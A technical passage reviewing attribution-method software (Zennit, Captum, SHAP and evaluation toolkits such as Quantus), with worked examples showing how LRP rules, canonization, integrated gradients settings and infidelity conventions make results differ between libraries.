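This design makes new rules easy to add. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, for an LRP package in the Julia language, gives one formula for the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. The rules differ only in the value of ε and in a function applied to the weights and biases. Zennit has a similar general-purpose class, which a programmer uses to define a rule by supplying the changes to the layer's inputs and parameters.

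According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, rules overwrite the gradient, composites assign rules to layers, and canonizers rewrite parts of the network that the rules cannot handle properly. A composite can select layers by type, name or position. The built-in composite EpsilonGammaBox assigns the combination of rules that Anders and colleagues recommend, so naming it in a paper specifies most of the LRP configuration.

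The user still has to supply some numbers. The "box" in EpsilonGammaBox is the rule for the first layer, which needs the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h. It divides relevance in proportion to xw − lw⁺ − hw⁻, where w⁻ is w if w is negative and zero otherwise. For the example neuron, limits of −3 and 3 give the features about 0.92 and 0.08 of the relevance, while limits of 0 and 3 give them 0.75 and 0.25. According to Zennit's documentation, users need to adapt the limits when they normalise their images, which most image pipelines do. The sample code from Anders and colleagues uses −3 and 3 with random data, so anyone who copies it for photographs should check the limits.

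The last component is the attributor, which runs the forward and backward passes. The simplest attributor, Gradient, computes an ordinary gradient without a composite and an LRP attribution with one. If the user gives SmoothGrad a composite, it averages LRP attributions instead of gradients. A script can therefore call a class named after one method and compute a mixture of two. Occlusion, a perturbation method, uses no gradients, so a composite has no effect on it.

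The user also chooses the relevance at the output. The sample code sets it to 1 for one class and 0 for the other 999, so the attributions add up to roughly 1 whatever the logit is. Starting from the logit instead multiplies every score by the logit, which preserves the ranking of features within an image if the logit is positive and reverses it if the logit is negative. It also gives images with large logits more influence on averages over a dataset.

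Zennit can save heatmaps as image files with an 8-bit palette, which makes it easy to change the colours later. These files store at most 256 levels, so pixels with slightly different scores can end up tied. A laboratory that wants others to recompute its rank correlations should share the original scores.

### Different attributions for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance as a requirement for attribution methods. If two networks give the same output for every input, a method should give them the same attributions. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function a network computes. LRP violates it because its rules work on individual layers, and different layers can compute the same function.

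Batch normalisation layers are a common source of this problem. They make training more stable by rescaling the values passing through the network. After training, each layer subtracts a fixed mean, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

Suppose network A is a neuron with weights (3, −1), and network B is a neuron with weights (−3, 1) followed by a batch normalisation layer that only multiplies by −1. Both compute 3x₁ − x₂ and have a gradient of (3, −1). At the input (1, 2), the z⁺ rule gives (1, 0) for network A. For network B, a relevance of 1 passes back through the normalisation layer to the neuron, where only x₂ has a positive weight, so x₂ receives all the relevance and the result is (0, 1).

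Canonization solves this by merging the normalisation layer into the layer before it. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the formulas for the merged weights and bias:

w′ = w × g / √(v + ε)

b′ = (b − μ) × g / √(v + ε) + h

- w and b are the weights and bias of the layer before the normalisation.
- μ and v are the fixed mean and variance.
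- g and h are the learned scale and shift.
- ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the epsilon rule.

In network B, g is −1, v is 1, and μ, b and h are zero. Ignoring ε, the merged weights are −1 × (−3, 1) = (3, −1). Network B is now the same as network A, so every rule gives both the same attributions. Zennit merges the layers just before it assigns the rules and restores the original network afterwards.

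The order of the layers can make the merge harder. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covers normalisation before and after the activation function. If the normalisation comes directly before a convolution that pads the edges of the image, the merged bias has to vary with position, which a standard convolutional layer does not support. In DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer feeds many later ones, a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU, adjusting the ReLU's threshold to keep the output the same, and then merge as usual.

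Residual connections need a different treatment. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, usually with a plus sign in the code. PyTorch attaches layer hooks only to modules, the objects that represent layers, so it can't attach one to a plus sign. The derivative of a sum is 1 for both terms, so without a rule the backward pass sends the full relevance down both branches. A relevance of 4 becomes 4 on each branch, or 8 in total. If all the other layers conserved relevance, eight blocks would multiply the total by 256. Zennit's canonizer for ResNets temporarily replaces the plus sign with a Sum module, which a rule can handle. If the branches contribute 3 and 1 to the sum, the rule splits the relevance of 4 into 3 and 1.

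Canonization handles only the patterns that someone has written a canonizer for. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested attribution methods on grids of four images, using a version of the network in which three of the images could not affect the output. LRP correctly assigned those three images no relevance. But Rao and colleagues note that someone could construct an equivalent network in which LRP does assign them relevance.

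### Measured effects of canonization and rule choice

Most of the evidence that canonization improves explanations comes from 2022. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) reports a benefit for rule-based attributions on two image classifiers with batch normalisation, VGG-16 and ResNet18. Later that year, Pahde and colleagues tested four classifiers on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They computed the attributions with Zennit and scored them with Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. Two of Zennit's authors, Samek and Lapuschkin, were on the team.

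Their faithfulness score is the average fall in the class score under a version of pixel flipping that blurs whole regions, so higher is better. Each cell gives the result without canonization and then with it:

| Network | Excitation Backprop | LRP, alpha-beta composite | LRP, epsilon-plus composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
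| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

The gains are large for DenseNet-121 and small or absent for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, the alpha-beta composite had the highest score of the three methods before canonization and the lowest after. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite does not suit EfficientNets. The reversal also makes rankings of LRP variants on EfficientNet-B0 hard to interpret unless a paper states whether the researchers canonized the network.

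On ResNet-18 with the alpha-beta composite, canonization raised the share of relevance inside the box around the labelled object from 0.69 to 0.75. But it also made the attributions more sensitive to small changes in the image, raising the sensitivity score from 0.21 to 0.26 (lower is better). Canonization also usually made the explanations for different classes more alike, which counts as a fault in the test that compares them. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this happened because the relevance was more concentrated on the object, and they advise caution with the test.

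The choice of rules matters at least as much. Some of the rule combinations that Zennit provides come from *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, a 2020 paper by Kohlbrenner and colleagues. Pahde and colleagues searched for the best values of γ in VGG-13, a smaller version of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each group, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings, or 2,592 when each is run with and without canonization.

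The best setting differed for each score. The value of γ in the earliest layers largely determined how stable the attributions were under small changes to the image, while the value in the final dense layers had the most effect on how much they differed between classes. High values in the earliest layers seemed to help with faithfulness, localisation and sparseness. The best early-layer value for faithfulness depended heavily on whether the network had been canonized, so a laboratory that takes γ from a paper but skips canonization may end up with a poor setting.

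Rao and colleagues, at a different institute, provide somewhat newer evidence. They combined four confidently classified photographs of different classes into a grid and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. Attribution spread evenly across the grid would score 0.25. On VGG19 and ResNet152, LRP with the z⁺ rule in nearly all the convolutional layers scored higher than every other attribution method they tested. When they used the gamma rule instead and varied γ from 0 to 0.25, the results were highly sensitive to its value.

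This does not show that z⁺ is the most faithful rule. The score ignores negative attributions, and Rao and colleagues think this probably helps a rule that favours positive contributions. A network may also really use something in one of the other three photographs, for example when two of the four show dogs of different breeds.

### What the libraries support

In their January 2026 paper, Anders and colleagues compare Zennit, which they wrote, with four other attribution libraries. They concentrate on propagation rules, Zennit's speciality. Captum, another PyTorch library, offers many methods that they do not list for Zennit, including LIME, KernelSHAP and GradCAM.

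Their entry for Captum's LRP also doesn't match its code. They write that Captum supports only the epsilon rule and doesn't let users define custom rules or assign rules to parts of a network. In Captum's source code as of December 2025, a user can assign a rule to any layer by setting its `rule` attribute, and the epsilon rule is only the default. Captum also has a gamma rule, since SoftwareMill's *Source code for foxai.explainer.computer_vision.algorithm.lrp*, part of another explanation package, imports one from it. In the table below, the Captum row follows the code and the other rows follow Anders and colleagues.

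| Library | Framework | LRP rules | Assigning rules to layers | Canonization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch | All common rules, custom rules | Ready-made and custom composites | Yes |
| Captum | PyTorch | Epsilon by default; gamma, z⁺ and custom rules | By hand, layer by layer | No |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | All common rules | Ready-made combinations, hard to customise | No |
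| TorchRay | PyTorch | None under the name LRP | No | No |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow/Keras | Epsilon | No | No |

TorchRay does include Excitation Backprop, so it can compute z⁺ attributions under another name. Anders and colleagues describe TorchRay and DeepExplain as unmaintained.

Anders and colleagues are right that following the published recommendations takes more work in Captum. If a researcher sets no rules, Captum applies the epsilon rule to every layer that has a default rule, including batch normalisation layers, which the researcher has to merge separately. Captum has an addition module for residual connections, but the network's code has to use it.

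Captum deletes the rules from the layers at the end of each call. If a script assigns gamma rules once and then loops over a dataset in batches, only the first batch gets the gamma rule. The remaining batches get the epsilon rule, with no error message as long as every layer has a default. The `verbose` option would reveal the change because it prints the rule for each layer.

The documentation can also mislead users. According to the description in Captum's code, LRP attributions add up to 1, and users must multiply them by the output score to compare them with other libraries. But the code already multiplies them by the score before returning them. Anyone who follows the instructions multiplies twice, so a feature with a relevance of 3 at a logit of 10 ends up with 30.

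Rules with the same name can differ between libraries. A user on GitHub reported that Captum's version of the z⁺ rule removes negative weights, whereas the published rule removes negative contributions, as Zennit's version does. The two approaches give the same result if no input is negative, as after a ReLU. But with inputs (1, −2) and weights (3, −1), the contributions are 3 and 2 and the output is 5. The published rule gives (3, 2), while removing the negative weight gives (5, 0). Negative inputs are common in the first layer because of image normalisation.

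A rule can also change between versions of one library. Zennit's documentation for version 0.4.7 describes its gamma rule as the original, which is meant for positive inputs. By version 0.5.0, the same name refers to a generalised rule from *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021), which also handles negative inputs and outputs. The two rules give the same results when all inputs are positive, so the change would go unnoticed in most layers of a ReLU network.

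Even the notation for the alpha-beta rule varies. Anders and colleagues give α = 2 and β = −1 in the table of rules, while Zennit's documentation has α = 2 and β = 1. This mismatch is relatively harmless because, according to the documentation, Zennit rejects negative values with an error.

Running the same analysis in a second library can reveal such mistakes if its code is independent of the first. For instance, tdhook adapts its LRP rules from Zennit and one other package. Agreement between tdhook and Zennit is therefore weak evidence that either is correct, because they could share a bug.

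## The same method in different libraries

*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews six packages that explain classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings and speech. As part of the review, the researchers ran the same attribution methods through different libraries. Most methods gave identical results, but the two versions of integrated gradients (IG) produced very different results.

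### Integrated gradients on heart recordings

The classifier was a convolutional network that takes electrocardiograms (ECGs) as input. ECGs record the heart's voltage over time on twelve channels called leads. Peter and colleagues trained the network to distinguish recordings with right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from healthy ones. They used 3,316 recordings from the public PTB-XL dataset, half of them healthy, and reported a test accuracy of 96.98%.

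They explained the predictions with the packages TSInterpret, which calls the Captum library, and SIGN-XAI-2, which calls the Zennit library. Both ran IG with a zero baseline and 50 steps. Two correct implementations with the same settings should give almost the same attributions.

| Comparison over 443 recordings | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | −0.14 |
| Median rank correlation | −0.17 |
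| Standard deviation | 0.11 |
| Recordings with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean Jaccard index of the top 5% of points | 0.26 |

A Jaccard index of 0.26 means that the two maps share about 41% of their top points, compared with about 5% for two unrelated maps. The packages therefore partly agree on where the strongest scores are, even though their rankings of all the points have a slight negative correlation.

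Right bundle branch block typically produces an M-shaped pattern in lead V1. In the example that Peter and colleagues show, only the Zennit-based map highlights it. They count this against the other map, but the network may have recognised the condition from another part of the recording. The other map could then be the faithful one, even if it looks wrong to a cardiologist. A completeness check would be better evidence. Captum can run one when it computes the attributions, but Peter and colleagues do not report the result for either package. Two of the team, Gumpfer and Hannig, also co-wrote the 2023 paper behind SIGN-XAI-2.

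The number of recordings is also inconsistent. They describe the 443 as the whole test set, but a 10% test split of 3,316 recordings contains about 332. The accuracy of 96.98% fits 321 correct predictions out of 331, but no whole number of correct predictions out of 443 rounds to that percentage. This probably matters little, because comparing two programs does not require recordings the network has never seen.

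The other four methods were saliency (plain gradients), occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution. Peter and colleagues report that each gave identical explanations across packages once the parameters matched. But their list of methods doesn't include feature ablation for SIGN-XAI-2 or deconvolution for TSInterpret, so those two results must come from other pairs of packages, and only saliency and occlusion can serve as controls for the pair that disagreed.

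### Possible causes

The plain gradients came from the same network through the same two packages. If one package had loaded different weights or confused leads with time points, the plain gradients would have differed too. The cause is more likely to be something that affects IG but not plain gradients. Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause, and several remain possible given the documentation of the four packages.

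One is the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the IG formula. Captum multiplies by this factor by default. Zennit's documentation describes the result as "the path integral of the gradients" and does not mention the factor. An ECG signal has both positive and negative values, so with a zero baseline the factor reverses the sign of every score where the signal is negative. Suppose four time points have average gradients of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and voltages of −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 2. Multiplying them gives −0.4, 0.15, −0.1 and 0.2. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.8, yet the first point has the largest absolute score in both. A missing factor could therefore explain why the maps had a negative rank correlation but shared many of their top points, if Peter and colleagues chose the top 5% by absolute size.

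The packages may also have explained different outputs. In Captum, the user of a classifier selects one class. In Zennit, a user who does not supply a target gets the sum of the gradients of all the outputs, each weighted by the output's own value. If a network has two softmax outputs, p and 1 − p, the gradient of the second is the negative of the gradient of the first, so the weighted sum is (2p − 1) times the gradient of p. For a recording with p = 0.9, every plain gradient value is therefore 0.8 times what it would be if p alone were explained. The ranking of the values stays the same, and the map is also unchanged if the package scales each map to a fixed maximum.

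IG is different because p changes along the path. If the flat line at the baseline has a p of 0.1, the weight there is −0.8, and every point on the path where p is below 0.5 counts with the wrong sign. The attributions then add up to the integral of 2p − 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, which is 0, when they should add up to 0.8. This mistake could pass the plain-gradient control and still make the IG attributions wrong. However, the sample code on the SIGN-XAI-2 page of PyPI, Python's public package index, titled *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, supplies a target for a single class, so a user who followed it would avoid the problem.

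The integration rule is a less likely cause. Captum uses Gauss–Legendre integration, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them so that smooth functions need few points. Zennit's documentation does not name its rule. For the function x₁x₂ from the earlier examples, 50 equally spaced points ending at the input give each feature an attribution of 3.06 instead of the exact 3. Errors of this size would not reverse a ranking unless the gradients changed very abruptly along the path.

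The wrapper packages add further steps. TSInterpret normalises the scores and applies temporal saliency rescaling by default, according to *TSR*, FZI's documentation for the package's gradient methods. The rescaling masks time points and channels separately, scores each, and multiplies the two scores. TSInterpret's example on PyPI runs IG with rescaling on. If Peter and colleagues had left it on for IG but not for saliency, they would have compared two different methods. They write that the parameters were identical but name only the baseline and the number of steps. Normalisation is harmless if the package divides the whole map by one positive number, but scaling each lead separately can change the order of points across leads.

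The code SIGN-XAI2 uses for IG may depend on the version. The current PyPI page does not list IG among the supported methods, and SIGN-XAI2's *Getting started* shows users how to import Zennit's attributors directly. An earlier PyPI description lists IG, in a PyTorch implementation that used "zennit with custom hooks". Peter and colleagues give no version numbers, so their IG could have been Zennit's own code or something built on top of it.

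The cause is therefore unknown. The comparison is good evidence that two published packages can produce very different maps under the name IG with the same baseline and number of steps. It is much weaker evidence that Captum and Zennit themselves disagree. Running both libraries without the wrappers would test that directly, and even a linear function could narrow down the cause. For f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 4x₂ at (4, −1), with a zero baseline, the candidates give different answers:

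| Computation | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Average gradient without the input factor | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| IG with gradients weighted by the output | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| IG divided by its largest absolute score | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The output is 4, so only the first row passes the completeness check. The gradient is constant along the path, so any standard integration rule gives the right answer.

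### Networks with known answers

Programmers call a small check of this kind a unit test. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) present *XAI-Units*, a collection of such tests for attribution methods. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each does one simple thing, such as adding up weighted features, and they generate data for each network. For most of the tabular tests, they can then work out the scores a method should give. They ran Captum's versions of seven methods on 1,000 data points per test and repeated each experiment five times.

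All seven methods did well on the weighted sum. On other tests, correct code can still have a high error. Suppose, as in one test, that one feature adds 1 to the output and a second feature cancels that effect. Lee and colleagues expect scores of 1 and −1. But if the cancelling feature is switched on first, neither feature changes the output, so the Shapley values, which average over both orders, are 0.5 and −0.5. A program that computes Shapley values perfectly would fail this test because the expected scores measure something slightly different.

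The correct answer is more certain in the test that exposed a problem in Captum. The network computes a logit for each class and applies softmax to get probabilities. Some features, which Lee and colleagues call common features, add the same amount to every logit and so have no effect on the probabilities. An explanation of a probability should give these features a score of zero. The mask error is their mean squared score, so a correct method has a mask error of zero.

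Six of the seven methods had an error of 0.000 on the hand-built network. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each neuron with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the features. Lee and colleagues then changed what DeepLIFT explained:

| Output explained by DeepLIFT | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, Captum's default code | 62.9 ± 80.5 |
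| Logits | 0.991 ± 0.016 |
| Logits, with normalisation | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

The error in the first row varied so much between runs that its average means little, but it is clearly not zero. The 0.991 in the second row is not a mistake in the same sense, because common features do change the logits, and a correct explanation of a logit attributes part of the logit to them.

The normalisation step comes from the 2017 paper that introduced DeepLIFT. It subtracts a feature's average contribution to all the logits from its contribution to each one. This removes the part of the contribution that cannot affect the probabilities. With three classes, a feature that contributes 1 to every logit has an average of 1, so all three scores become 0. A feature that contributes 2, −1 and −1 has an average of 0, so its scores don't change.

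The DeepLIFT paper recommends this step for explanations of logits, but Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied it to explanations of softmax outputs instead. A researcher who used Captum's default code to explain probabilities could therefore have reported that a network relied on features that had no effect on its predictions.

Testing on a trained network would not have revealed the problem. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the same data, with three hidden layers and an accuracy of 94.4%. On this network, DeepLIFT's error was 0.002, compared with 0.001 to 0.007 for the other methods. They do not explain why DeepLIFT's error was so low, but the network may have learned to ignore the common features, which carry no information about the class. If almost none of their signal reached the last layer, a mistake there would have had almost no effect.

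Lee and colleagues tested Captum as it was in 2025. Anyone using DeepLIFT from a later release can repeat the test to see whether its behaviour has changed.

Their results also differ within one library, between Captum's two routines for estimating Shapley values, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling. The errors of these routines were 0.470 and 0.055 on the test with cancelling features, and 0.355 and 0.010 on a network that computes a logical AND. KernelSHAP's larger errors seem to come from using too few samples, at least on the first test, whose 20 features have over a million subsets. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that KernelSHAP struggles because it fits a linear model to a nonlinear network, but that fit gives the exact Shapley values for any network when every subset of features is included.

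### One name for several computations

Correct code can also give different results because libraries use the same name for different computations. Occlusion usually hides one small window of the input at a time. According to its documentation, Zennit hides everything outside the window by default. For the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3), hiding either feature lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the usual version gives both features a score of 6. Zennit's default shows only one feature at a time, which gives an output of 0, so both features get a score of 0. Peter and colleagues got identical results for occlusion, presumably because they changed this setting.

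TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for decision trees, has two modes in the widely used shap library. The interventional mode fills in missing features from background data. The tree-path-dependent mode follows both branches at a split on a missing feature and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way, so it needs no background data.

Consider a tree that returns 10 if two features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Of its 100 training rows, 40 are (1, 1), 40 are (0, 0), 10 are (1, 0), and 10 are (0, 1). The average output is 4, so the SHAP values for the input (1, 1) must add up to 6. The tree splits on x₁ first. If only x₁ is known, the interventional mode draws x₂ from all the rows, half of which have x₂ = 1, and gets an expected output of 5. The tree-path-dependent mode uses only the 50 rows with x₁ = 1. In 40 of them x₂ is also 1, so it gets 8. If only x₂ is known,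 both modes get 5.

| Mode | First split | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | either | 3 | 3 |
| Tree-path-dependent | x₁ | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Tree-path-dependent | x₂ | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The function treats the two features alike, but the second mode gives three times as much credit to whichever the tree tests first. This violates implementation invariance, as does the effect of batch normalisation on LRP. In the shap library, the mode can depend on whether the user supplies background data, so two researchers may use different modes without choosing either.

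GradCAM varies in a similar way. The published method ends with a ReLU, which removes negative scores, while Captum's version keeps them unless the user asks for the ReLU. If two regions of an image have scores of 1 and −3, the published method gives 1 and 0. A researcher who uses Captum's default and then takes absolute values would report that the second region matters more.

Sometimes the user's code does not determine which library runs. TSInterpret offers IG through a single class, which uses Captum for PyTorch models and tf-explain and shap for TensorFlow models. A laboratory that moves its model from one framework to the other therefore also changes which attribution code runs.

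"IG with default settings" also means different things in different libraries. The default number of steps is 50 in Captum and, according to Seldon's *integrated gradients*, in Alibi. It is 20 in Zennit and, according to PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients*, in PnPXAI. innsight's *IntegratedGradient* describes an option in that R package to leave out multiplication by the input. Captum has a similar option, so the number of steps and the baseline do not fully specify the result.

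Hardware and software versions can cause smaller differences. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100 million + 1) − 100 million gives 0, while (100 million − 100 million) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and a different processor model or PyTorch version may split them differently. Most of these differences are tiny. They can swap the ranks of features with nearly equal scores, but they are very unlikely to explain a mean rank correlation of −0.14.

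### How common the differences are

Peter and colleagues counted 51 attribution and other explanation methods in the six packages, compared five, and found a disagreement in one. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of methods that disagree would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

Peter and colleagues excluded methods whose parameters differed between packages or that ran on different frameworks, so the methods they compared were not a random sample either. SmoothGrad, for instance, is missing although both TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2 offer it. Methods with mismatched parameters are the most likely to give different results in ordinary use, so the comparison may understate how often researchers run into the problem.

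Several of the six packages also share code. Quantus takes its 26 explanation methods from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain. The package tsCaptum wraps Captum, and XTSC-Bench gets its methods from TSInterpret, which relies on Captum for PyTorch models. A comparison of two of these packages may therefore run the same Captum code twice.

Lee and colleagues add seven methods from one library, with one confirmed discrepancy. Their tests do not depend on a second library, so they can catch an error that several packages share. But the tests that compare scores with exact expected values use small artificial networks, so a method that passes them may still have errors in code that only large image or language models use.

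These two studies are weak evidence of how often libraries disagree in general. Researchers are also more likely to report a disagreement than a match, so even a longer list of published cases would not give a reliable estimate.

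## How explanations are scored and why scores differ between toolkits

Once researchers have computed attributions, they usually score them with an evaluation toolkit, which adds settings and code to the study. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, counted 86 metrics in 17 toolkits. Infidelity had the most implementations, with versions in four toolkits, so they used it to test whether the toolkits' scores agree.

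### Infidelity

Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the change in the output when the input changes. Lower is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact. The formula is

INFD = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

- x is the input and f is the output under explanation.
- I is the perturbation, and Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from feature i.
- φᵢ is the attribution of feature i.
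- E is the average over many perturbations, usually random ones.

The sum is the change that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that occurs.

For the linear function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, changing the inputs by I₁ and I₂ changes the output by 3I₁ + 4I₂. The attribution (3, 4) predicts this change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. If a program instead returns (6, 8), double the correct values, its predictions are wrong by 3I₁ + 4I₂. When I₁ and I₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average squared error is 9σ² + 16σ² = 25σ². The infidelity is then 0.25 for σ = 0.1 and 25 for σ = 1, so a reader needs to know σ to judge whether 0.25 is a good score.

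Rescaling the attributions causes a similar problem. Dividing (3, 4) by its largest value gives (0.75, 1), which has an infidelity of about 14.1 at σ = 1. The attribution (6, 8) becomes the same (0.75, 1), so rescaling gives the perfect attribution a much worse score and the faulty one a better score. The toolkit attribench multiplies the predicted changes by a computed factor before comparing them with the real ones. The best factor for (6, 8) is 0.5, which reduces its infidelity to zero. Captum's *Metrics* lists a normalisation option, which is off by default. These corrections make scores easier to compare, but they also hide errors of scale, such as an attribution that is twice as large as it should be.

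The units of the attribution matter too. A gradient gives the change in output per unit of input, which is what the formula requires. IG gives each feature's total contribution, so at the input (2, 1) with a zero baseline it returns (6, 4). If the perturbations set one feature at a time to zero, the output changes by 6 and 4 respectively. Some code uses the amount subtracted in the sum, (2, 0) or (0, 1), while other code uses a mask with a 1 for each changed feature, (1, 0) or (0, 1).

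| What the code puts in the sum | Infidelity of gradient (3, 4) | Infidelity of IG (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount subtracted | 0 | 18 |
| Mask of changed features | 4.5 | 0 |

Both attributions are correct, and only the convention determines which one scores better. InterpretDL slides a grey square over the image and uses a mask of the pixels that changed. Captum can divide the perturbation by the difference between input and baseline, which turns (2, 0) into (1, 0) in this example. Captum users have to specify whether the attributions already include multiplication by the input, and a mistake here could reverse the ranking.

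### One metric in four programs

Le and colleagues scored explanations of a single handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. They used the classifier from the 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues that introduced infidelity. Quantus generated three heatmaps, using IG, GradientShap (another name for expected gradients) and Saliency (plain gradients). Le and colleagues then scored them with the original 2019 code and with three toolkits, using default settings throughout. They left out the fourth toolkit, XAI-Bench, because it would have needed significant adaptation.

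| Program | IG | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency divided by IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus 0.3.1 | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum 0.5.0 | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL 2.4.1 | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods' scores differ greatly. Saliency's score is 216 times worse than IG's in Quantus but only 1.3 times worse in Captum. GradientShap's score is closer to Saliency's in Captum and closer to IG's in the other three programs.

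Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default perturbations. This is plausible, since making the noise ten times larger in the linear example multiplied infidelity by 100. But in that example, changing the size of the noise multiplies every attribution's infidelity by the same factor, so the ratios between methods would stay the same. The last column therefore suggests that the toolkits also used different kinds of perturbation or different conventions, unless the network's nonlinearity explains the change. Le and colleagues did not run the toolkits with one shared perturbation function, which would have separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the code.

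It is also unclear what "default" meant for Captum. The current version has no default perturbation function, so users must supply one. If version 0.5.0 was the same, Le and colleagues must have supplied a function that they do not describe. Quantus has a default, but its signature lists the perturbation function and the patch sizes as "None", so users have to read the code to find out what the default does.

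Sampling noise may account for some of the smaller gaps. Quantus and Captum now draw ten perturbations per input by default. In the linear example, an average over ten Gaussian perturbations has a standard error of about 45% of the true infidelity (√(2/10)). IG and GradientShap differ by only 3% in the Quantus row. If the scores in that row are nearly as noisy, a second run might reverse the ranking of the two methods, although using the same perturbations for both would make this less likely. Le and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

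The matching order is still informative. Three methods can be ranked in six ways, so if each toolkit had ranked them at random, all three toolkits would have matched the original code in only 1 of 216 cases. However, Saliency was far behind in three of the four rows, and an order that holds for one image may not hold for the next. Le and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different toolkits but consider comparisons within one toolkit useful. Their table is much stronger evidence against comparing across toolkits than for comparing within one.

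In a newer comparison of attributions for heart recordings, Peter and colleagues also looked for metrics that appear in more than one of the toolkits they reviewed. They found only ROC-AUC, which Quantus and time_interpret both implement, and report that the two versions gave consistent values. They may have missed shared metrics that go by different names. Le and colleagues, for instance, found that Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus and Sensitivity in Captum are the same metric.

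ROC-AUC requires a mask showing which features ought to be relevant. It is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Suppose four features have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first and third are relevant. The relevant feature has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Doubling every score does not change ROC-AUC, and calculating it involves no choice of how to perturb the input. Two correct programs should therefore agree on ROC-AUC, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on metrics that do perturb the input. The two studies cover only two metrics between them, so they cannot establish how often toolkits disagree.

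### Pixel deletion tests

Pixel flipping and similar tests remove the pixels ranked most important and measure how far the output falls. A pixel can't be removed from an image, so the code replaces it with another value, and the ranking of methods can depend on that value. Take 3x₁ + 4x₂ at (2, 1) again. Filling in zeros lowers the output by 6 for x₁ and by 4 for x₂, so an attribution that ranks x₁ first scores higher. If the dataset averages are (1, 0), filling in the averages lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 4 for x₂, so an attribution that ranks x₂ first scores higher. The fill-in value works like the baseline in IG. A test that fills in black may therefore favour IG with a black baseline, because both measure change from the same reference.

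In photographs, the shape of the deleted area can also reveal what was there. If a heatmap covers a bird exactly and the test paints those pixels grey, the classifier may still recognise the bird from its outline. Its output then falls very little, and the heatmap scores poorly because it matched the bird's shape. Rong and colleagues analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. They found that different deletion tests then agreed more closely.

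Tests can also delete the least important pixels first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. A different map can score better under each order. For example, the function x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ outputs 1.6 at (1, 1, 1). The table shows its output after one and two deletions, with deleted features set to zero, for two maps that rank the features differently.

| Ranking in the map | Most important first | Average (lower is better) | Least important first | Average (higher is better) |
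|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.6, then 0 | 0.3 | 0.6, then 0 | 0.3 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, then 0 | 0.5 | 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.6 |

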